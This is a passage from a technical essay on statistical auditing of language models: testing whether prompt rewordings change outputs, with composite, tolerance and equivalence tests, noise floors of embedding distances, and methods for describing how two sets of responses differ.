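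The test needs a threshold because the tester sees only a sample of the equivalent prompts. Even if the new prompt belongs in the set, its rate will almost never equal one of the m sampled rates. In the theory, the null hypothesis therefore includes every rate between the lowest sampled rate, a, and the highest, b.

### Balancing prompts against responses

Suppose first that the tester knows all the rates exactly, and that the equivalent prompts have rates spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. The hardest case for the test is a new prompt at the edge of this range, say at 0.4. With ε at 0.05, an equivalent prompt is close enough only if its rate lies between 0.4 and 0.45, which is a quarter of the range. Each sampled prompt therefore misses with probability 0.75, and all m miss with probability 0.75ᵐ. The general bound is

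P(false rejection) ≤ (1 − ε / (b − a))ᵐ

To keep this at or below 0.1, m must be at least 9, because 0.75⁸ is 0.1001 and 0.75⁹ is 0.075. A stricter threshold needs more prompts, and with ε at 0.01, m must be at least 45.

In practice the tester has to estimate the rates, which adds a second source of error. By a standard inequality, the estimated gap between two prompts is within √(log r / r) of the true gap, except with probability at most 2/√r. With m gaps, the probability that any of them is further off is at most 2m/√r. Adding this to the earlier bound, with ε reduced by the possible error, gives the paper's Theorem 2:

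P(T > ε) ≤ (1 − (ε − √(log r / r)) / (b − a))ᵐ + 2m/√r

The first term falls as m rises, but the second grows, so adding prompts helps only if r grows faster than m². For the range 0.4 to 0.6, with ε = 0.05 and a level of 0.1, the bound requires roughly the following numbers of responses.

| Equivalent prompts (m) | Responses per prompt (r) | Total (m × r) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2,140,000 | 19 million |
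| 12 | 272,000 | 3.3 million |
| 15 | 182,000 | 2.7 million |
| 30 | 365,000 | 11 million |

Nine prompts are enough when the rates are known, but using about 15 is much more efficient when they are not. These figures are conservative because the bound covers the worst case. In simulations by Acharyya and colleagues, the actual rate of false rejections was often well below the bound.

Adding prompts also reduces power, the probability of rejecting when the new prompt really is different. With more equivalent prompts, one badly estimated rate is more likely to land close to the new prompt's and prevent a rejection.

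The procedure first estimates a and b from a small pilot sample, then searches for the m, r and ε that give the highest guaranteed average power within a fixed budget, subject to the bound. The printed algorithm has 2m/r where the theorem has 2m/√r, so it is worth checking the formula before implementing the procedure. In the paper's own example, m is 26 and r is 192,307. The printed term is 0.0003, but the theorem's term is 0.119, which alone exceeds the intended level of 0.1. The actual error rate may still be below 0.1, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

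### The Fisher experiment

For the full experiment, Acharyya and colleagues built the equivalent set by combining variants of Fisher's title and name with "was a" or "worked as a" and "statistician" or "biostatistician". Every prompt ended with "Was he a great man?", and a system prompt told Llama 3 8B to answer only yes or no. They set the temperature high, at 1.9. They then tested three new prompts, which described R.A. Fisher as a statistician, a geneticist or a eugenicist.

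The composite test largely stopped rejecting the "R.A." version. It rejected the eugenicist prompt more often than the geneticist prompt, which fits the intuition that "eugenicist" changes the question more. It detected the geneticist prompt reliably only with a larger budget. The researchers tried budgets from 20,000 to 10 million responses. At level 0.1, the smallest budget that met their validity condition was 2 million. For smaller budgets, they reused the settings from the 2-million-response test, which they caution probably exaggerates the test's power.

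The experiment used roughly 20 million responses and took 100 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, at a total cost of about $200. That is affordable, but the responses were one-word answers from a small model. Generating treatment recommendations of several hundred tokens each with a large commercial model would cost far more.

The example with 26 prompts also shows how much change the test tolerates. The estimated range of equivalent rates ran from 0.898 to 1, and ε was 0.085, so a new prompt would have to lower the rate of "yes" to about 0.81 before the test could be expected to reject. No increase in the rate could lead to a rejection, because the range already extends to 1.

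### How the choice of set affects the result

The user decides which prompts are equivalent, and the test does not check that decision. Acharyya and colleagues include "biostatistician" in the set but leave out "geneticist", although Fisher was both a statistician and a geneticist. Someone interested only in whether the model admires Fisher might include all three occupations, which would probably widen the range of rates and make the test reject less often. A single bad choice can have the same effect. If 19 equivalent prompts have rates near 0.90 and one garbled prompt has a rate of 0.50, the test will not reject a new prompt with a rate of 0.50.

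Human raters or an LLM judge can help decide which prompts belong in the set, but they rarely give a clear yes or no. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether pairs of reworded instructions required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which the paper treats as highly equivalent, yet the models' verdicts were inconsistent across the rewordings. A tester has to decide whether 76 is high enough to include a prompt in the set. A cut-off of 90 might have excluded many of the prompts that caused the inconsistency.

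A prompt can pass the test without meaning the same as the others, because the test compares only rates of "yes". "Is Paris the capital of France?" would presumably get a "yes" almost every time. That rate falls inside the range from 0.898 to 1, so the prompt would pass even though it has nothing to do with Fisher.

The bound also assumes that the equivalent prompts' rates are evenly spread, but the researchers' histogram shows that they were not. If most rates cluster near 0.95 and only a few lie near 0.90, a random sample may contain none of the low ones. A legitimate rewording at 0.90 would then be further from its nearest neighbour than if the rates were evenly spread, and false rejections could exceed the bound.

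Comparing ranks would avoid this assumption. For the new prompt and each of the m equivalents, the tester finds the distance to the nearest other prompt, and rejects the new prompt only if its distance is the largest. If the new prompt is just another random draw from the same set, this happens with probability 1/(m + 1), apart from ties. Nineteen equivalents therefore give a 5 percent significance level, whatever the number of responses per prompt. But auditors usually choose the new prompt deliberately rather than at random, so the test could reject a legitimate but unusual rewording far more than 5 percent of the time.

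The ranks work with any distance, so they would also suit open-ended answers, which the theorems do not cover. Acharyya and colleagues show why this is needed with their energy test on Gemma 2. They asked the model to "Describe why you think RA Fisher was a great statistician", with and without dots after the initials, and compared embeddings of 100 responses to each version. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test undesirably often rejected the hypothesis that both spellings give the same distribution of responses. They tested only the simple null hypothesis, and they expect that a composite version with no assumptions about the distributions will need "a radically different approach".

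### Stating a tolerance

The tester can specify the largest acceptable difference instead of collecting equivalent prompts. Liu and Gandy state the possible null hypotheses in terms of D, the true distance between two distributions, and θ, a margin fixed in advance.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | D = 0 | The distributions differ, perhaps trivially |
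| Tolerance | D ≤ θ | They differ by more than θ |
| Equivalence | D ≥ θ | They differ by less than θ |

In the Fisher example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so an equality test rejects the hypothesis that there is no gap. With a margin of 5 points, a tolerance test rejects the hypothesis that the gap is within the margin, so the dots matter. With a margin of 10 points, an equivalence test on the same data rejects the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the margin, so the two spellings count as equivalent.

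Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a tolerance test for finding out whether a company has altered a model. They send the same prompts to the old and new models and give each response a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, updates it:

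new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / exp(θ)

Here s and s′ are the two models' scores, and φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to make the wealth grow. Richter and colleagues define D as the largest average value of φ(s) − φ(s′) that any permitted network can achieve. If D is at most θ, the average multiplier is at most (1 + θ)/exp(θ), which never exceeds 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and, as soon as it reaches 20, reject the hypothesis that D is at most θ at the 5 percent level.

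The researchers took their tolerances from changes they considered harmless. Different sampling settings for Llama 3 8B gave a distance of 0.0038 in toxicity scores. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model trained further on other tasks. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance between a plain prompt and one with worked examples. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a stronger multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 samples.

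The same calculation would work for one model given two versions of a prompt, if the tester can score the behaviour of interest, such as whether a response recommends surgery. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable score for some behaviours, including deception.

A fixed tolerance is stricter on an unstable model than the composite null hypothesis is. If a model's rate of "yes" swings between 0.4 and 0.6 across equivalent prompts, the composite test accepts any rate in that range, while a 5-point tolerance around the original prompt's rate would flag many of the equivalent prompts. An auditor who uses the composite test should report the range as well as the decision, because a wide range is itself a fault in the model.

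Acharyya and colleagues suggest that a tolerance might depend on the size of the edit, with each changed character allowed to move the rate by at most some constant. The constant is unknown but probably large, judging by their own example. If two dots account for a shift of 7.8 points, the constant is at least 3.9 points per character, and an edit of ten characters could move the rate by 39 points.

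### Showing that a difference is small

A tester who wants to claim that a rewording made no important difference needs an equivalence test, because failing to reject equality is not enough to support that claim. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated an equivalence margin in advance.

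The simplest equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One has to reject the hypothesis that the difference is θ or more, and the other has to reject the hypothesis that it is −θ or less. At the 5 percent level, this amounts to requiring that the 90 percent confidence interval lie entirely between −θ and θ. If both prompts have the same true rate p, the number of responses needed for each prompt is about

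n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / θ²

for an 80 percent chance of success. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, but because both tests must reject, that value gives only a 60 percent chance when the true difference is zero. For a rate of 0.9, a margin of 5 points takes about 620 responses per prompt and a margin of 1 point about 15,400.

On the same data, an equality test can detect a difference and an equivalence test can show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points. Twelve models performed equivalently in the two languages by that standard, but an equality test on a matched subset of the puzzles found differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them.

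An average can also stay nearly the same when individual changes cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 9.12 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.54 percent from wrong to right. If a rewording made a medical model start recommending surgery to some patients and stop recommending it to just as many others, the overall rate would pass an equivalence test. To detect the change, the tester would have to compare the rates for each patient.

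For open-ended responses, Liu and Gandy provide an equivalence test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. The true distance is at most the distance between the two samples plus the samples' errors. The test estimates those errors by resampling the data, and declares equivalence if the observed distance plus an allowance for them is below the margin θ. A simpler version based on a normal approximation declared equivalence too often when the margin was small or the data had many dimensions, as embeddings do.

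Choosing the margin θ is harder for embeddings than for rates, because few people could say what an embedding discrepancy of 0.05 means for a patient. Liu and Gandy propose setting θ to the smallest value at which the test can establish equivalence with a chosen power. That value depends on the number and variability of the responses collected, so it reflects the test's precision rather than how much difference a user could accept. Even with a sensible margin, the embedding's weaknesses remain, so the test might declare two sets of responses equivalent when one of them reverses a recommendation.

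## Reading the size of a distance

An ω of 0.22 can't be interpreted by itself. In the persona experiment, GPT-4's medical roles had values from 0.20 to 0.25, including 0.22 for the doctor, and the robot from the future had 0.15. None of these changes was significant. Values in this range can occur when nothing has changed, so the robot's lower value doesn't show that it changed GPT-4's advice less than the doctor did.

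### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance that the procedure gives when nothing has changed. Rauba and colleagues found no significant effect of any role for prompts of 900 tokens, but the eight values of ω still ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, which suggests how high the noise floor can be.

Two finite samples from one distribution almost never fill the bins in exactly the same proportions, and ω counts every mismatch as distance. If the similarities were independent of one another, the average ω with no real difference would be about

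(h − 1) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / (8 ln 2)

where h is the number of bins that contain any similarities, and n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two lists. With 780 and 1,600 similarities, 20 bins give a floor of 0.007 and 100 bins give 0.034, so finer bins raise the floor. The similarities are not independent, since all 2,380 come from just 80 responses, so the real floor is higher. If each list carried only as much information as 40 independent values, the formula would give roughly 0.17 for 20 bins.

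The floor also depends on how much the responses vary. If a model always gives the same response, every similarity falls in one bin, so h is 1 and the floor is 0. Varied responses spread the similarities over many bins, which raises the floor. The same ω can therefore be significant for one model and not for another. The NeurIPS reviewer role gave an ω of 0.28 with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, but the result was significant only for the two GPT models.

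Some software libraries, including Python's SciPy, return the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a divergence of 0.05 appears as 0.22. Rauba and colleagues give the formula for the divergence but call ω the "JSD distance", a name that usually refers to the square root. New values are directly comparable with published ones only if both calculations use the same version.

### A distance that includes ordinary variety

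More responses lower the noise floor of ω, but some distances stay above zero however many responses the tester collects. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use one such distance in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. Their maps place language models close together if the models give similar probabilities to the same set of responses. To see whether the maps also reflect meaning, they sampled ten responses from each of eight models to each of 10,000 prompts and embedded the responses. They defined the semantic distance between two models as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the two models' responses to the same prompt.

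For a single prompt, let m and m′ be the average embeddings of the two models' responses, with each embedding scaled to length 1. The distance is then

D = 1 − m · m′

If the two models have identical output distributions, m equals m′ and D is 1 − ‖m‖², which is zero only if every response has the same embedding. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 1 − ‖m‖² is the total variance of the embeddings, meaning their average squared distance from m. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, and two responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.805. Comparing such a model with itself would give a D of about 0.195.

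Rearranging the formula separates the difference between the models from the variety within each:

D = ½‖m − m′‖² + ½(1 − ‖m‖²) + ½(1 − ‖m′‖²)

The first term is half the cosine energy distance, and the other two are half of each model's variance. If two models have identical distributions with a variance of 0.30, their D is 0.30. If two other models each have a variance of 0.05 and the energy distance between them is 0.20, their D is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The identical pair therefore appears twice as far apart as the pair that differs.

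Oyama and colleagues use D only to check whether it rises with their probability-based distance, which it does. The offset could affect that check because it differs between pairs of models, depending on how varied each model's outputs are. Their bootstrap confidence intervals show how much D depends on the choice of prompts, but do not remove the offset.

The offset matters more when a study follows a distance over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) infers that different companies' models are growing more similar from a fall in the average cosine distance between them. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. The distance could fall without any change in ‖m − m′‖² if each model's own responses became more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues found signs of such repetition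 in 15 models released between 2024 and 2026. Distances within each model changed significantly on 22 of their 25 measures and fell on 17 of those.

### Subtracting and standardising

The permutation test already produces an estimate of the noise floor. Each shuffle gives a value of ω for two groups that differ only by chance. If these values have an average of ω̄ and a standard deviation of σ, the tester can report

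excess = ω − ω̄

z = (ω − ω̄) / σ

Suppose the shuffled distances for GPT-4 average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The comedian's distance of 0.32 has an excess of 0.12 and a z of 4, and the doctor's 0.22 has an excess of 0.02 and a z of 0.7. The robot's excess is −0.05, meaning only that the real labels separated the responses less than a typical shuffle does. Testers should leave negative values as they are, because replacing them with zero would push averages over many perturbations above zero even if none had any effect.

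Subtraction also matters when planning how many responses to collect. To correct for testing many perturbations, Rauba and colleagues suggest collecting more responses, with the number proportional to 1/ω². Here ω should be the real effect the tester hopes to detect. With the figures above, someone who used the comedian's raw 0.32 instead of the excess of 0.12 would collect only a seventh of the responses needed.

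Like a p-value, z measures the strength of the evidence. It is a poor measure of size, despite its form, because it keeps growing as the tester collects more responses. The shuffled values shrink towards zero, while a real difference stays about the same.

A standardised effect size that does not grow this way compares the shift with the variety of the responses. Schaeffer and colleagues split the variance of a pooled collection into the variance within each model and the variance between models. The same split works for two prompts with equal numbers of responses:

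share = ¼‖m − m′‖² / (W + ¼‖m − m′‖²)

Here W is the average of the two prompts' variances, and the share is the proportion of the variation in the embeddings that the choice of prompt accounts for. In the earlier surgery example with ω = 0, the energy distance was 0.1 and the variances were 0.1 and 0. W is therefore 0.05, and the share is 0.025 / 0.075, or one third.

The tester can also measure the floor by sending the original prompt again and running the whole procedure on the two batches of responses. This requires more model responses than shuffling, but it also detects problems that shuffling would miss, such as a model update between batches. Embeddings can vary too. When Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed embeddings with the same OpenAI model, individual cosine similarities for one prompt shifted by up to about 0.016. One extra batch gives only one value of the floor, so the tester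 needs several extra batches to see how much the floor varies.

### Placing a distance between two reference points

Subtracting the floor fixes the zero point but does not show whether the remainder is large. For that, the tester needs a second reference point. Qiu and colleagues use pairs of responses drawn at random across prompts and models, and calculate a normalised score:

N = (random − between) / (random − within)

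"Within" is the average distance between two responses from the same model to the same prompt, and "between" is the average for two different models. N is 1 if different models are no further apart than repeated responses from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. With their embedding distances,

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905

The table compares this with other measures of the same responses. The last column divides the between-model distance by the within-model distance.

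| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N | Between ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 1.74 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | 1.22 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | 1.12 |
| Whether the responses use headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 | 5.05 |

Different models look almost interchangeable when measured by embedding distance, but much closer to random pairs when measured by BLEU. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The last column complicates this conclusion, because moving from one model to another raises the embedding distance by 74 percent but the BLEU distance by only 12 percent. By this ratio, the models differ more in their embeddings than in their wording.

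The two calculations disagree because they use different baselines. Random pairs of responses answer different questions, so an embedding that mainly reflects topic places them very far apart. Any two answers to the same question then look close by comparison. The ratio has its own bias, because BLEU distances cannot exceed 1 and the within-model distance is already 0.837, which leaves little room for a larger distance. Qiu and colleagues advise treating N as a relative ranking and reporting the raw distances with it.

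Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter reference point based on pairs of responses that express different ideas in answer to the same prompt, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 when a language model labelled the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm grouped the responses. Responses to different prompts had a median of about 0.11.

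N depends heavily on the choice of upper reference point. For example, two models might be 0.25 apart, with a within-model distance of 0.195, as in the metaphors above. If the upper reference point is the distance between responses to different prompts, 0.89, then N is 0.92 and the models look nearly identical. If it is the distance between different ideas about the same prompt, 0.30, then N is 0.48 and the models look about halfway to expressing different ideas.

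N can also compare two prompts, with the original and changed prompts in place of the two models. "Within" should then be the average of the two prompts' values. If the tester used only the original prompt's value, N would be exactly 1 in the surgery example and would again fail to show the change in advice.

### A ladder of reference distances

Two reference points are still far apart, so it helps to add known changes between them. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) built such a scale for differences between models. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the number of extra bits per byte needed to encode one model's text with another model's probabilities. Training the same small model from different random starting points gave a divergence of about 0.1. The median was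 0.40 for fine-tuning a model, 0.95 for two models of the same type and 2.2 for two models of any type. A value of 0.1 is a substantial change between consecutive saved versions of a model in training, but a minor one between models of different types.

A tester can build a similar ladder for the responses to one prompt. Each step compares the original responses with a second batch that contains a known change.

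| Reference change | What the second batch contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | New responses to the original prompt | No deliberate change |
| Paraphrased response | New responses, reworded with the same advice | "Stop smoking" becomes "Give up cigarettes" |
| Changed detail | New responses with one fact altered | A check-up in three months becomes one in six |
| Reversed recommendation | New responses with the main advice reversed | "Start a statin" becomes "Do not start a statin" |
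| Different topic | Responses to an unrelated question | Advice on repairing a bicycle |

Every step should use the same number of responses, embedding model and distance measure as the real test. The energy distance suits this better than ω, because if the original responses are very uniform, paraphrases, reversals and answers about bicycles could all reach the maximum ω of 1.

The ladder has to be rebuilt for each prompt. In Schaeffer and colleagues' clustering of responses to 50 prompts, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The average distance between two responses from the same model also varies by prompt. It was 0.146 for metaphors about time and 0.259 for metaphors about food, so a D of 0.20 would be above the floor for time and below it for food. The values also change with the embedding model and the length of the responses.

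The ladder shows how the embedding orders these known changes and where a new distance falls among them, but its steps are not equal. Suppose the energy distance is 0.03 for paraphrases, 0.02 for reversals and 1.5 for a different topic. A distance of 0.75 is half of 1.5, but that does not mean the topic has half changed.

The ladder also cannot identify which kind of change occurred, partly because a perturbation may affect only some of the responses. If it reverses the advice in a fraction f of them, the average embedding moves only f times as far, and the energy distance is f² times its full value. With the figures above, reversing half the responses gives 0.005, a quarter of the value for reversing them all and a sixth of the value for harmless paraphrases. Even for single pairs, cosine similarity is only a modest guide to content. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs that shared an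 idea with pairs that did not. For a typical prompt, the pair with the shared idea had the higher similarity 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Real embeddings can also place paraphrases farther from the original than reversals, as in that invented ladder. *Focus On Facts* (2026) compares each source text with a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the style, and with a near-copy that changed the facts but kept almost all the wording. Before any special training, the embedding model gave the near-copies a higher similarity to the source, by 0.165 on average. Some of the rewrites were much longer or more rhetorical than the source, so a light paraphrase would probably have moved the embeddings less. But a prompt such as "Act as a child" also changes the style of a response heavily. In a smaller example, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in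 Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports the similarities among a model's conclusion, the reference answer and other sentences. The reference answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity of any pair.

In *Focus On Facts*, fine-tuning on such examples raised the average similarity to 0.982 for the faithful rewrites and lowered it to 0.950 for the altered copies, which put the two kinds of change in the right order. Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a standard deviation, went from −2.80 to 0.34, so the gap was still small compared with the variation between texts.

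If paraphrases produce larger distances than reversals of meaning, an auditor cannot fix the problem by choosing a better threshold. Any threshold high enough to allow a change of tone would also allow "Do not start a statin" in place of "Start a statin".

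## Saying what changed in the responses

A distance alone can't support an auditor's claim that "the model now recommends a statin more often". Suppose a tester collects 20 responses to each of two prompts about a patient's heart health. Six responses to the original prompt recommend a statin, compared with 15 to the changed one. Counting statin recommendations would reveal this gap, but the tester may not know in advance what to count. A tester who counts enough different things will also find gaps like this by chance.

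### Finding the responses behind the distance

The tester can work backwards from the distance to the responses that produce it. For the maximum mean discrepancy, the tool for this is the witness function. Its value at any point v in the embedding space is

f(v) = (average similarity of v to the original responses) − (average similarity of v to the changed responses)

The value of f is high for the kinds of response that the original prompt produces more often and low for those that the changed prompt produces more often. The tester calculates f for every response, sorts the responses by f and reads both ends of the list.

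With cosine similarity, f(v) is v · (m − m′), where m and m′ are the average embeddings of the original and changed responses. The average of f over the original responses minus its average over the changed ones is ‖m − m′‖², the cosine energy distance, so f divides the distance exactly among the responses. In the earlier example, the original prompt produced surgery and radiation equally often, and the changed prompt always produced surgery. This makes f −0.1 for surgery and 0.1 for radiation, so the radiation advice that disappeared is at the top of the list, even though ω was 0.

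Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, point out that nobody can plot the witness function when embeddings have many entries. Its peaks also need not be the places where a test can best tell the two distributions apart, because f ignores how much the similarities vary. They search instead for a few points, called test locations, where the difference is large relative to its variation. For a single location v and n pairs of responses, they calculate

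zᵢ = k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v)

λ = n z̄² / s²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are an original and a changed response, k is a similarity function, and z̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the z values. If the z values for 20 pairs have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, λ is 20 × 0.01 / 0.04 = 5, which exceeds the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. The researchers choose v to maximize λ on half of the data, then calculate λ on the other half. The threshold remains valid because the second half was not used to choose v.

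They tried this on papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS, representing each paper by its use of 2,000 words. The test compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on neuroscience and rejected the null hypothesis in nearly all of 500 trials, compared with 30 percent when they placed the location at random. The words that most often had the largest weights were "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb", some shortened to their stems.

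The researchers judged this list themselves and called it highly interpretable. But they had sorted the papers into topics by keywords in the titles, and those keywords included "spike", "cortex" and "markov", so the task was fairly easy. The ranking also ignores whether a weight is positive or negative, so a reader has to know already that "cortex" belongs to neuroscience.

An ordinary embedding makes the last step harder, because its entries do not stand for words. The tester gets a point in the embedding space, reads the responses nearest to it and has to guess what they have in common. Another run may find a different point, since two sets of responses can differ in several ways at once. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) adds that the search is slow and that splitting the data can reduce the test's power.

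### Grouping responses that mean the same

Comparing groups of responses avoids the need to interpret a point in space. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure a model's uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* outlines the procedure. The tester samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and calculates the entropy of the groups:

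H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A separate model checks for entailment.

For a perturbation test, the tester pools the responses to both prompts, groups them and compares how often each group occurs under each prompt. Comparing the two entropies would not be enough, because entropy can barely change even when the responses change a lot. If the statin responses form one group and the rest form another, an increase in statin recommendations from 30 to 75 percent lowers the entropy H only from 0.88 to 0.81 bits.

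The result is easy to read, because the tester can describe a group by quoting one of its members. But mutual entailment is a strict standard for long responses. "Start a statin and stop smoking" entails "Start a statin", but not the other way round, so the two go in different groups. Twenty pages of advice, each with a unique detail, would form twenty groups of one, leaving nothing to compare.

The tester can first split the responses into single claims, or check entailment in one direction only, by asking whether each response entails "the patient should start a statin". The second option produces the counts of 6 and 15, but someone must first think to check for the statin recommendation.

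Choosing how finely to group responses also takes judgement. *Beyond One Output* (2026) found that people who work with language models had no shared idea of what a distribution of texts is. One had prompted a model for stories and could not say whether they were similar, since their plots differed but all were about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Published tests of semantic entropy measured how well it detects wrong answers, so they do not settle how well the groups describe a difference.

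### Having a language model propose descriptions

A language model can read samples from both sets of responses and suggest how they differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked it to complete a sentence about how they differed. They repeated this with different samples to get 60 candidate descriptions. Because a description that fits five texts may not fit the rest, they then had a second model look at 400 random pairs, one text from each collection, and pick the text that fitted each description better. They ranked each description by how often the model picked the text from the collection it was meant to describe.

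The most noticeable difference is not always the one the tester cares about. A comedian's answers will differ from ordinary ones mainly in their jokes, and a model asked for "the difference" will probably mention the jokes first. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore include the user's goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, in the prompt. They also set aside half of each collection to check the descriptions.

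A description can also be too vague to test, as when two readers disagree about which of two answers is "more thoughtful". *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) has two LLM judges apply every proposed trait to the same pairs of responses and drops any trait on which the judges barely agree. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

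Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) come closest to a perturbation test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's responses with and without an instruction in the prompt to adopt a persona. GPT-5 read 20 responses from each version and described how they differed. Another model then received the description and one new response at a time, with no indication of which version had produced it, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the response matched each side of the description. If the description is accurate, responses from the two versions should receive different scores.

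This procedure favors descriptions that combine several differences, because each one helps identify the source. One validated description of a model retrained on reasoning examples mentions narrative asides, contradictory claims, step-by-step analysis and ethical limits in one sentence. Such a description can pass even if one of its clauses is false. An auditor who wants to report a particular clause, such as "recommends a statin more often", has to test it separately.

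### Embeddings with readable entries

If every entry of an embedding had a clear meaning, the tester could see which entries changed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) build such embeddings in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers. Training pushes it to keep nearly all of these numbers at zero while retaining enough information to reconstruct the activations. Each number then tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

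The researchers pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B, but the text can come from any model. The autoencoder produces 65,536 numbers per token, one for each feature, and they keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. A language model has labelled most of the features by comparing passages that activate a feature with passages that don't. To compare two collections of texts, the researchers count how many texts in each collection activate a given feature, then have a language model summarise the features whose counts differ most.

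In a comparison of ten models, Grok-4 (2025) offered further help 46 percentage points more often than any other model. A procedure without the autoencoder, in which a language model proposed differences and a program grouped them, found the same tendency and almost the same gap. The autoencoder used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as the language-model procedures.

Feature labels can be misleading. When the researchers rewrote responses in an "organized" tone, a leading feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". For an "imaginative" tone, the label of one leading feature was about groups gathering to share stories. Both features may have responded to something real, but a tester who relied on their labels would have described the change badly.

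*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the autoencoder's descriptions with ones that a language model proposed directly. The two methods were similarly accurate, but the autoencoder described the text more superficially. For two versions of a Gemini model, the language model wrote that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder's description mentioned pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7 percent of the older version's responses and 13.9 percent of the newer one's.

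Kempf and colleagues pass the prompt through the reader model along with the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions. In a perturbation test, the two prompts differ, so a feature could reflect the edit to the prompt even if the responses were identical. Pairing every response with the original prompt avoids this problem.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) investigates whether a system that converts a model's activations into sentences can also describe the result of subtracting one activation from another. This requires the conversion to be compositional, meaning that subtracting activations corresponds to subtracting their meanings. The method also needs access to the activations, and a change in them may not appear in the responses.

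### How often the descriptions are right

The published success rates use quite different standards.

| Work | What counted as success | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2022 | One of five descriptions was close to a human-written one | 76% of 54 tasks | The researchers, without knowing which system wrote it |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | The description matched a planted difference | 27% of problems | Claude 1.3 |
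| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | The difference held up on new texts | 13 of 21 descriptions | Crowdworkers |
| Dunlap and colleagues | The system found a difference that people had found | 8 of 10 | The researchers |
| Pope and colleagues | The description matched the persona | 65% of topics | Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked against humans |
| Jiang and colleagues | One of the top five features matched a known difference | 0.75 for film genres, 0.80 for tones (1 is perfect) | GPT-5 |

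The 76 percent figure is generous because it counts the best of five attempts and includes near matches, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". Only 31 of the 54 tasks, or 57 percent, had a description with mostly the same meaning as the human one. The 27 percent figure comes from a harder task, in which the system had to give a single answer. Each pair of collections also differed in a more obvious way that the goal ruled out, such as one being in English and the other in French. The rate fell to 15 percent without the goal, and to 8 percent with the goal but without the checking step.

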